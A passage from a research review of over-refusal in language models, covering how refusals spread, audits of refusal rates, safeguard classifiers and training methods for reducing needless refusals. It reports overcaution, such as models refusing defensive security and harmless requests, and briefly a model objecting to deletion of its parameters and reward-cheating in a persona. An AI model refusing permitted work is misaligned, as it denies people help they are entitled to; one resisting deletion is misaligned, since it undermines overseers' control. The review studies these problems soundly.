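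### Internal resemblance to harmful requests

If refusal spreads by similarity, the requests a model wrongly refuses should resemble harmful ones inside the model. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers suggested that they do, with both 100 and 1,000 prompts of each kind. The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between prompts, which is 1 when two patterns of internal activity point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In all three models, over-refused prompts were closer to malicious prompts than ordinary prompts were.

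They then translated the activity at each layer of Llama3-8B into the words that activity made most likely. Ordinary prompts produced words like "sure" and "glad", and malicious ones produced "sorry" and "unfortunately". Harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse produced a mixture of both.

Zhang and colleagues infer from the similarity in activity that a training step against a malicious prompt moves the model in nearly the same direction as a step against an over-refused one. This inference relies on theory, as they measured only the activity, not the gradients (the directions in which training changes the parameters). Lu and colleagues' similarity estimates are more direct evidence because they compare the effects of parameter changes.

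Xue and colleagues asked whether internal similarity predicts which ordinary requests a model will refuse. They trained Llama 2 on only refusals and gave it requests from Koala. For each one, they found the 5, 10, 15 or 20 stripped training requests that produced the most similar internal activity in the model. The Koala requests that the model refused were closer to the stripped requests than the ones it answered were.

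This fits the idea that refusals spread by similarity, but the measurement may be partly circular. Xue and colleagues measured activity in the later layers at the end of the request, just before the model starts to answer. The trained Llama 2 refused 95% of the stripped requests, so another request might resemble them at that point simply because the model was about to refuse it too. Measuring similarity before safety training, or in earlier layers, would avoid this problem.

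Recent work on separate signals for harm and refusal makes the concern more serious. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model in which the difference between harmful and harmless requests was clearest around layer 9. The refusal signal kept growing until much later layers, and its cosine similarity to the harm signal never exceeded 0.10. This helps explain how the model could detect harm in every language tested but refuse more reliably in some than in others.

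*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar separation in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. The model's harm signal distinguished harmful requests from matched harmless ones very well (*d′* = 5.0), and its cosine similarity to the refusal signal was only 0.16. Both studies build on work by Zhao and colleagues from 2025. If a model's harm signal separates such requests and the model still refuses the harmless ones, the fault lies in how it uses the signal to decide, not in the signal itself. Neither result establishes this for over-refused prompts, which would require measuring the harm signal on harmless requests that the model actually refuses.

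Zhang and colleagues compared over-refused prompts with ordinary instructions of all kinds. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the middle layers of three models group prompts by task, and that an over-refused prompt lies within its own task's group, close to prompts the model answers. Such a prompt may therefore look harmful next to a random instruction but fairly ordinary next to other requests for the same kind of work.

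Similarity only partly explains which requests models refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied requests from people defending computer systems against attack. On average, models refused 32.7% of the ten prompts most similar in meaning to a refused one, compared with 12.3% of prompts similar to an answered one. Refusals clustered by meaning more than by single keywords, but models still answered about two-thirds of the prompts closest to a refused one. The study doesn't show whether the clusters lie near harmful examples from training.

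### Where refusals fail to spread

Some refusals hardly spread beyond the setting in which the model learned them. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to admit when they couldn't answer a question. These refusals come from ignorance rather than concern about harm, but they raise the same question about spread. In one experiment, only half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When tested without the instruction, the model failed on every unanswerable question.

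The model had apparently learned to follow the instruction rather than to recognise unanswerable questions. It may seldom have written "I don't know" without being told to, so reinforcement learning would have had few such answers to reward in the half of the data that lacked the instruction.

In the same study, refusal still depended on an instruction, but it did carry over from short answers to long ones. The main training gave a correct short answer 1 point, "I don't know" 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. Of the two resulting models, Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of the questions in a test that called for long answers, and the other declined about 20%.

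Trained behaviour also seems to spread more when the training context is close to how the model usually behaves. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models trained on a narrow behaviour while playing a character, such as a competitor. The behaviour mostly stayed with that character, unless the researchers had first trained the model to respond in character much as it normally would. With that extra stage, a measure of how closely cheating for reward was confined to the competitor character fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. Developers usually teach refusal to a model in its normal role, so by this account refusals are more likely to spread.

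Refusals also spread poorly among requests that produce dissimilar internal activity in the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested this with two groups of questions that models answered wrongly. Internal activity was similar across the first group but varied by subject in the second. Models trained to refuse 1,000 questions from the first group learned to refuse others like them, but refused only 28% of questions from the second group. Even models trained on the second group refused only 33% of new questions from it.

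Trained refusals may depend on how a request is worded, which would explain why a safety-trained model can refuse a request in one wording and answer another that seeks the same information. The Llama3-8B model that Zhang and colleagues trained with negative preference optimization complied with none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, but with 24% of those in a set that presented requests in an unusual format. Its refusals had also spread to harmless requests that sounded harmful.

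### Caution and a model's picture of itself

Anthropic has suggested that refusal might also spread through a model's picture of itself, as well as through the similarity between requests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, argues that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model's understanding of who it is. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. If Claude had to follow this rule even when it didn't serve the person, Claude might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than meeting the person's needs.

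Askell and colleagues' current understanding combines two claims, that cautious behaviour changes a model's self-image and that the self-image then changes other behaviour. A model that had come to see itself as self-protective might therefore become evasive about tax or car repairs, which have little in common with emotional topics. If refusals instead spread through similarity between requests, its answers on those subjects should change little. Askell and colleagues give no experimental results for their idea.

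There is good evidence that something like the second step can happen. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned reactions that reflected one belief about the self, such as being incapable or capable. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained words that named the belief.

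The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire about other matters, such as how they would cope with a situation or explain an event. The models chose the answer that matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Training on emotionally neutral reactions didn't have this effect, and a general shift towards positive or negative answers couldn't explain the increase.

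The effect also extended to factual questions. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable replied "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the reactions of someone who felt capable, even to questions they could answer correctly. Wu and colleagues predicted this before testing and found it in all five sets of models. Reactions to a late bus share no topic with factual questions, so similarity between requests probably doesn't explain the effect.

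But the training data expressed a consistent outlook, whereas the constitution's example is a habit of recommending professionals. The study didn't test whether training a model on cautious advice changes its self-image. It also compared two opposite beliefs, so part of the gap could come from models trained on data expressing a sense of capability attempting more answers. The models' judgements about other people changed about as much as their judgements about themselves, so they may have learned a general view of how people react rather than a view of themselves specifically.

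The size of the shift depended on how the sentences were presented, which suggests that the model's self-image plays some role. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22 points when the sentences appeared as the model's own replies, 16.5 as another person's thoughts and 11.2 as examples on a therapy worksheet. Mixing in reactions from a second belief weakened the effect. Ordinary safety training mixes refusals with many helpful answers, so any effect on self-image might be weaker there too.

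Other work suggests that a trained self-image has specific effects. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to identify with one thing, such as their parameters or the current conversation. A model trained to identify with its parameters objected to their deletion 45 percentage points more often, although no training example had shown it objecting to anything. But the training didn't make models more protective in general. Across all the versions, resistance to losing something else fell in 14 of 20 cases. If refusal works similarly, a self-protective self-image might make a model evasive where it could be blamed, but not everywhere.

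One result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compared models trained on risky financial advice with models trained on prudent advice. The risky advice made a Llama model's answers 41 points more self-interested. The prudent advice had no such effect, and it reduced the model's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points. Training on careful advice alone evidently doesn't necessarily make a model self-protective or quicker to refuse. But the constitution's example involves caution that goes against the user's interests, while the prudent advice was presumably good for the person who received it.

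Training can also have broad effects without the model forming a self-image. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one at a time, and measured how each changed the models' adherence to 66 values. Similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would affect the other (rank correlation 0.05). Similarity in the models' internal activity when they applied the values was a much better predictor (0.45). Two kinds of caution could therefore be linked inside a model even if their descriptions have little in common.

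*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that changing the internal activity associated with a model's persona affects refusal. The experiment altered the persona directly, so it can't show whether training on refusals would alter the persona.

Wu and colleagues' method could be adapted to test the whole hypothesis. A researcher could train one copy of a model to recommend professional help for every emotional problem, even when this wouldn't help the person, and train a second copy on the same recommendations presented as another adviser's words. If the first copy described itself as more self-protective and also became more evasive about tax and car repairs, while the second did not, self-image would be the more likely explanation. If both became evasive only about health and relationships, similarity between requests would be enough to explain the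 result.

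## How much do deployed models over-refuse?

Over-refusal varies widely between released models. In a May 2026 audit of 21 open models, which anyone can download, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Mistral-7B refused 0.04% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and Airavata refused 40.7%. The audit also used XSTest; ToxiGen, a machine-written collection of hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups; and BOLD, a set of mostly harmless prompts taken from Wikipedia. The table gives the OR-Bench results for some of the models.

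| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered with unsafe content |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 5.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all the models, there was almost no correlation (−0.03) between the over-refusal rate and the rate of harmful content. But this figure depends heavily on Airavata, which did badly on both measures. Without Airavata, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.38, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to produce somewhat less harmful content. With so few models, that could still be chance. Qwen-2.5-72B did well on both measures, so both rates can be low in the same model.

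The results also depend on the test. Airavata refused half of the harmless ToxiGen prompts but only 1.6% of the questions in XSTest. The XSTest rates are probably too low for every model, because each one matches a whole number of refusals out of 450, and only 250 of XSTest's 450 questions are safe. If Al Hasan and Biswas divided by all 450, Llama-2-7B's published rate of 9.8% means that it refused 44 safe questions, which is 17.6% of the 250.

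Some refusals seem to depend on a prompt's subject rather than its purpose. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. When one prompt expressed pride in being Jewish, Llama-3-8B declined to give a response that might seem discriminatory. The models were more likely to produce harmful content about people with disabilities. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety training data contain many attacks on prominent racial and religious groups and few on disabled people. They didn't examine any training data, but their explanation would fit the controlled evidence that refusal spreads to requests resembling the harmful training examples.

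### Single questions and long conversations

The audit counted a safe answer to a harmful prompt as a success, so it doesn't show whether models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. Yuan and colleagues measured both kinds of refusal with their Exaggerated Safety Benchmark, which has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. They judged the replies by hand and counted partial refusals.

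DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of the safe prompts and Llama-3.3 refused 5.4%. DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model, refused 21.1%, and Qwen2-VL, a small model that also processes images, refused 27.4%. (The paper's text gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, but its breakdown by type of prompt supports the lower figure.) Qwen2-VL refused prompts about fiction and history especially often. It refused nearly half of the questions about historical events, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3 answered all of them.

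In this study, models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. DeepSeek-R1 refused 81.3% of the unsafe prompts, Llama-3.3 refused 83.8% and Qwen2-VL refused 90.9%. Qwen2-VL was more prone to refuse than DeepSeek-R1, but that explains only part of the difference between them. Qwen2-VL was also worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, with a *d′* of about 1.9, compared with about 2.7 for DeepSeek-R1.

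Models refused much more often in long conversations, which Yuan and colleagues tested with their 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 70% of the first five prompts but 56% of all 20, which implies about 51% for the last 15. Qwen2-VL's rate fell from just under 40% to 27%.

These figures probably overstate over-refusal. Most of the prompts are safe because of the scenario description, which the models saw only with the first prompt. Each later prompt came with up to four of the model's latest replies. From the sixth prompt on, these no longer included the reply to the first prompt, so a model could have lost the information that made the request harmless, and a refusal may then have been reasonable.

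### Requests from people defending computer systems

Prompts written for a benchmark may not resemble what people ask at work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* analyses 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request served a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. These rates count generic advice without usable detail as a refusal. All three models date from 2024.

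The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained security-sensitive terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for the other requests. The study sorted real requests by keyword instead of writing matched pairs, so the requests with these terms may also have involved riskier tasks, even though the study calls the two groups semantically equivalent.

Alarming words can't explain most of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 120 requests contained one of these words, and that fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals were responses to those requests. A classifier that used the overall meaning of each request predicted refusals fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. One that used only the alarming words and any statement of authorization scored 0.57.

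Refusal also varied by task and was highest for the defensive tasks that overlap most with an attacker's. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading activity logs.

Stating a legitimate purpose didn't reduce refusals. When students mentioned that they were on the defending team or taking part in a sanctioned competition, the models refused 21.8% of their requests, compared with 11.6% otherwise. The models refused 50% of requests that also contained a security-sensitive term, but there were only about ten of these.

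Students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when they expected a refusal, which would produce the same pattern even if the statements had no effect. When the researchers removed the statements from the requests, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the statements increased refusals, though the rewording could also have changed other things. The researchers suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often pretend to be security researchers. A model that had learned this would estimate a higher chance of harm after reading an honest explanation.

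### Current models and their predecessors

The most heavily used commercial models now seem to refuse very few plainly harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports tests in seven languages on requests that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer. The table shows the results without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and with the one Anthropic uses on Claude.ai, its consumer site. It also gives the share of harmful requests where the model's response didn't help with the harm.

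| Model | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, no system prompt | Harmful requests handled safely, Claude.ai |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

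For all four models, the Claude.ai instructions increased both safety and over-refusal. Since the instructions don't change their parameters, training alone can't explain the over-refusal people encounter on the site.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones, but its safety overview gives no refusal rate for harmless requests. Anthropic, however, found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, but also over-refused more.

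Al Hasan and Biswas audited only one Google model, Gemma 2, an open model from 2024. Newer Google models were among those that refused very few XSTest prompts in the *Door-in-the-Face* study.

Rates in 2023 were far higher, for example 73% for Claude 2.1 on OR-Bench and 38% for Llama 2 on XSTest. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic uses its own prompts, most of which may be easier to recognise as harmless. The recent models in the *Door-in-the-Face* study refused far more often on the harder FalseReject set.

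The audit allows a fairer comparison, because Al Hasan and Biswas gave several generations of Llama the same OR-Bench prompts. Llama-2-7B, from 2023, refused 10.4% of them. Among the 2024 models, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1%, Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.7% and Llama-3.3-70B refused 0.3%. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal is fairly stable within a family of models, but these figures don't fit that conclusion well. Some of the improvement may have come with a loss of safety, since Llama-3.3-70B produced unsafe content for 4.4% of harmful prompts and Llama-2-7B for none. Llama-3.3-70B is also ten times as large as Llama-2-7B, so its lower refusal rate may not be due to better safety training.

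### Trained refusals and separate classifiers

Many of the blocks that users met in 2026 came from classifiers rather than from the model's trained refusals. Classifiers are separate systems that developers run to screen conversations for dangerous content, and they can stop a request that the model itself would have answered. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers, with trained refusals in the model, classifiers around it and later detection of misuse.

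Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, Fable for everyone and Mythos for vetted organizations. Fable has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November. Because Fable and Mythos have identical parameters, any consistent difference in their refusals must come from the safeguards.

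In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The score was lower because the cybersecurity safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Classifiers can also make a model look far more reluctant than its training made it. Without them, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of Anthropic's harmless test requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that with them, about 8% of the tasks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, mostly science questions, went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5. Another company, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The companies used different questions from Anthropic, and Anthropic deliberately blocks some legitimate but risky work,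 so not every block was an error.

A developer can adjust a classifier without retraining the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. For cybersecurity, Anthropic accepted a wider safety margin with Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable. Fable 5.1's classifiers still block more defensive coding than Opus 5's, but less than Fable 5's did. Anthropic deliberately set a low threshold for these blocks, so they are weak evidence of whether training makes a model's own refusals spread to harmless requests.

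OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can also hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

The two kinds of safeguard can also work together. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom the company's systems have flagged as potentially high-risk. The flag that triggers this caution comes from outside the model, so two people could send the same words and get different answers. A researcher testing from an ordinary account would never see the stricter behaviour.

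Some safeguards weaken a model's answers instead of making it refuse. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it limits how effective Claude is at helping to develop frontier language models. A judge model looking for refusals could classify a deliberately weakened answer as full compliance.

Al Hasan and Biswas's audit gives the clearest evidence of trained behaviour in released models, because they ran the models directly, without a company's classifiers. Anthropic's rates without classifiers or a system prompt also reflect the model alone. The cybersecurity study is harder to interpret, because the refusals could have come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o themselves or from any screening around them. None of these studies can show whether penalties caused the over-refusal, because none compared versions of a model trained with and without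 a penalty.

### Answering when a model shouldn't

A model that rarely refuses harmless requests can still respond unsafely to harmful ones. Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's harmless requests when it had no system prompt, but it handled harmful requests less safely than the three other models in the table. Anthropic found that it sometimes refused the explicit request and then gave related practical detail. In one case, it declined to name a dose for injecting a drug, then described specific ways to make the injection safer. Anthropic graded such answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use.

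Models can also be too willing to accept claims of authorization. Mythos 5.1 accepted claims it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, whereas the student defenders were refused more often when they explained themselves. Training a model to trust every such explanation would solve the students' problem, but attackers could then easily get help by lying.

Models also answer when they should ask a question first. Gupta, in *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, gave four models 400 prompts that were ambiguous, contradictory, nonsensical or short of necessary information. The models gave substantive answers to between 58% and 98.8% of the prompts that called for clarification, refusal or deferral. An instruction to seek clarification helped only GPT-4.1-mini. This failure can occur without harmful content, so a model could often fail this way and still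 refuse too many harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Gupta's results also included an apparent case of over-refusal that the test setup had caused. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused a series of ambiguous prompts, a "refusal cascade" that no other model showed, when the prompts ran one after another in a shared session. The cascade disappeared when Gupta repeated the test with a separate session for each prompt. Yuan and colleagues also fed models their own earlier replies, so earlier refusals may have led to some of the refusals late in their conversations too.

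## Does over-refusal resist being trained away?

Llama-3.3-70B refused far fewer harmless requests than Llama-2-7B, so safety training doesn't always leave a model with heavy over-refusal. But developers trained the two models separately, so the comparison doesn't show how hard it is to remove over-refusal from a model that already has it. During reinforcement learning, a model learns only from answers it writes itself, so it can get stuck refusing, much as Solomon's dogs got stuck.

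### Learning only from sampled answers

Suppose a model refuses a certain harmless request with probability *r*, and the reward is 1 for a helpful answer and 0 for a refusal. GRPO learns nothing from a group made up entirely of refusals, so it needs at least one helpful answer. The chance that a group of *n* answers contains at least one is

$$1 - r^n$$

With eight answers in a group, this is 7.7% when the model refuses 99% of the time, and 0.8% when it refuses 99.9% of the time. A developer could instead keep sampling until both kinds of answer appear. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that this takes an average of

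$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

answers, where *p* is the probability of a helpful one. The table applies both formulas.

| Refusal rate for the request | Groups of 8 with a helpful answer | Groups of 64 with a helpful answer | Average answers needed to get both kinds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 90% | 57.0% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47.4% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 1,000 |

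These rates are for a single request. A 99% refusal rate across 100 requests could mean that the model always answers one and always refuses the other 99. In that case, no group, however large, would contain both an answer and a refusal.

GRPO gives a rare helpful answer a lot of weight. In a group with one helpful answer and seven refusals, the normalized scores are 2.65 for the helpful answer and −0.38 for each refusal. Training then makes answering more likely, which improves the chance of another helpful answer in the next round. Over-refusal therefore mostly delays learning at the start, and becomes permanent only if the model practically never answers.

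*DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source reinforcement learning system that samples extra prompts and discards those whose answers were all right or all wrong. This makes training more efficient, but the same filter would remove from training the harmless requests that a model always refuses.

Leaving such prompts in the training data doesn't help much either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 maths problems for which a small model's 512 answers were either all right or all wrong. During training on these problems, the reward signal vanished and the KL term, which keeps the model close to its starting point, dominated the updates. In a model that already over-refuses, this term would help preserve the refusals.

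### The trap in safety training

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, had the reverse problem when they tried to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse disguised harmful requests that it usually answered. They used GRPO on about 800 disguised requests and about 800 plain harmful requests that the model already refused. In both sets, most of the answers sampled for the same request were alike, so the normalized scores gave almost no training signal.

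The reward also favoured well-explained refusals over curt ones. A graded reward like this can score refusals in the same group differently, but it would only improve an over-refusing model's refusals, without making it answer.

Despite the weak signal, the model went from refusing none of the disguised requests to refusing 48%. It may have occasionally refused one during training, or what it learned from the plain requests may have carried over to the disguised ones through the shared parameters. Either way, a model that seems never to produce a response can still learn it from its own samples.

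To make refusals more reliable, Markasserithodi and colleagues sampled many answers at a high temperature, kept the best refusals and used them for supervised fine-tuning. If the model produced no refusal for a request, another model wrote one. A developer could use the same procedure against over-refusal by collecting rare helpful answers instead.

Starting with less varied answers also appears to limit what reinforcement learning can achieve. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave a small Qwen model either light or heavy supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning with eight answers per prompt. The lightly fine-tuned model produced more varied answers and reached a better balance between safety and over-refusal. They attribute this to wider exploration, including on harmless prompts. But they varied the fine-tuning as a whole, so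 the result doesn't show how a high refusal rate for a particular request affects learning.

Several answers may also add little if they all follow the same reasoning. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) tested four open models that write out their reasoning before answering, using 1,000 harmful prompts. The reasoning rarely explored unsafe possibilities, and Kim and Kumar suggest that it often acts as a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. If models reason the same way about harmless requests that sound dangerous, eight samples could all repeat one decision. The test used only harmful prompts, so it didn't measure this directly.

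An older OpenAI experiment is harder to interpret. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that a model trained without supervised safety examples before reinforcement learning was still safe but over-refused more. The examples may have supplied helpful answers that reinforcement learning would rarely have found. However, the model trained without them started from a version trained only to be helpful, which presumably seldom refused, so the examples may instead have kept the other model from learning to over-refuse.

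### Supplying the missing answer

Supervised fine-tuning can work even when a model almost always refuses, because the developer supplies the helpful answer instead of relying on the model to produce it. In a simplified case, the model makes one choice, answering with probability *p* or refusing. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for answering and 0 for refusing, the average gradient on the model's raw score for answering is *p*(1 − *p*). In supervised fine-tuning it is 1 − *p*. When *p* is 1%, the gradients are 0.0099 and 0.99, so the supervised one is 100 times as large. GRPO narrows this gap by giving rare successes more weight, but it still gets no training signal from a group of sampled responses that are all refusals.

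Supervised fine-tuning can train a model on answers it would have refused to give. The closest equivalent in avoidance experiments is preventing the avoidance response, as Vervliet and Indekeu did. But the fine-tuned model doesn't have to discover that answering is safe, because each update makes the supplied answer more likely regardless of what would have happened if the model had given it.

Training a model on example answers does little to reduce over-refusal unless the examples resemble the requests that the model wrongly refuses. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, supervised fine-tuning tended to overfit to its training prompts, and reinforcement learning gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal. A developer might therefore use supervised examples to get the model answering at all, then reinforcement learning to make it more selective.

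Even the right examples have to compete with the rest of safety training. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, analysed this competition in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They define a refusal margin *m* for a harmless request, the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. After a small update on harmful requests, the margin changes by approximately

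$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\ \bar g_{\text{harm}}\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, and *ḡ*<sub>harm</sub> is the average gradient from the harmful requests. The other two gradients are for the harmless request, one with a refusal as the target and the other with a helpful answer. The angle brackets show how closely two gradients align. If the harmful gradient aligns more closely with the refusal gradient than with the helpful one, the update makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless request.

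Chen and colleagues found this pattern for harmless requests that sound dangerous. The gradients from harmful requests also resembled one another, so their effects added up, while those from harmless requests varied more in direction. A model can therefore keep over-refusing even though its training data include correct, helpful answers to these harmless requests.

In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the training that causes over-refusal is still going on, so over-refusal differs from avoidance that outlasts the danger. It is more like the behavior of an animal that still gets shocks in one room while an experimenter tries to teach it that a similar room is safe.

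### Helpful answers beneath the refusal

*Please refuse to answer me!* shows that models that over-refuse often can still answer, so removing over-refusal may not require teaching the answers again. When Qwen3-8B wrongly refused to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, its first word was "I", which had a probability of 61%. The five most likely first words also included "Kill" and "Sure", which could both have opened a helpful answer and had a combined probability of 1.3%. If the model answered only when it began with one of these two words, a group of eight samples would include at least one answer about 10% of the time.

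The presence of these words is weak evidence on its own, because a language model gives every token some probability. "It", which had a probability of 16%, could also have begun either an answer or a refusal. The study ran a better test by changing how the model chooses its words. Its method, adaptive contrastive decoding, compares the model's token probabilities with and without a system prompt that tells the model to refuse everything.

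If the prompt makes a large difference, the model was less inclined to refuse without it, so the method lowers the probability of the words that the prompt favours. If the model would probably have refused anyway, the method raises the probability of those words. In the Call of Duty example, "Kill" and "Sure" rose to almost 100% when the method lowered the probability of refusal words.

Adaptive decoding cut over-refusal by an average of 10.35 percentage points across three models and three sets of harmless prompts, without retraining. The table compares it with two simpler methods, one that always lowers the probability of refusal words and one that removes a refusal signal from the model's internal activity. The rates shown are averages across the models, and *d′* is calculated from those averages.

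| Method | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | *d′* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unmodified models | 29.5% | 99.5% | 3.1 |
| Refusal signal removed | 22.5% | 97.2% | 2.7 |
| Refusal words always made less likely | 14.8% | 97.5% | 3.0 |
| Adaptive decoding | 19.2% | 99.6% | 3.5 |

Both simpler methods made the models less cautious but did not improve discrimination. Adaptive decoding did improve it, although *d′* is imprecise when refusal rates are close to 100%. Since none of the methods changed the models' parameters, the models must already have been able to give many of the answers they withheld. But Gemma 2 still refused 33% of the harmless prompts with adaptive decoding, compared with 41% without it.

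Other methods change how a model represents requests. Zhang and colleagues did this during safety training by giving less weight to harmful examples that produced internal activity similar to that of over-refused prompts. They also trained the model to refuse after the beginning of a harmful answer, so it had more context for deciding whether to refuse. The table shows the results for the three models they also trained with DPO and NPO.

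| Model | Harmless prompts refused, before | After | Successful attacks, before | After | *d′*, before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 13.5% | 21.0% | 46.1% | 12.2% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 40.3% | 25.4% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 14.8% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Llama improved on both measures and Qwen hardly changed. Mistral over-refused more, but it became so much safer that its *d′* rose considerably. Zhang and colleagues had used OR-Bench prompts to decide which harmful examples to give less weight, so Llama's results on other tests are more informative. Its refusal rate fell from 44% to 25% on FalseReject but rose from 11% to 12% on a third set, PHTest.

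Before updating the model on harmless requests that sounded dangerous, Chen and colleagues removed the parts of the update that lay along the main directions of the harmful gradients. They also trained the model to represent these requests differently from harmful ones. Compared with the next-best method in each test, the combination performed up to 14% better on over-refusal and up to 1.2% better on safety.

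### How refusals fade and return

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that models learn formulaic refusals easily but often lose them during later training on ordinary tasks.

We can't infer how quickly over-refusals fade from how fragile justified refusals are. In the earlier distance illustration, the harmful request had a refusal strength of 1.00 and its benign neighbour 0.37. If later training reduced both by 0.5, the model would start answering the neighbour but still refuse the harmful request. Over-refusals would then disappear first because they started weaker.

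The decoding results fit this idea. Always making refusal words less likely reduced refusals of harmless requests by 14.7 percentage points and refusals of harmful requests by only 2, but *d′* hardly changed, which suggests the models had only become less cautious. Most of the harmful requests were probably so obviously harmful that the models still refused them, and less obvious ones might have got through as often as harmless ones.

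Later training may also affect over-refusal differently than a change in decoding does. A researcher could check this by training a model further on ordinary tasks and regularly testing it on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

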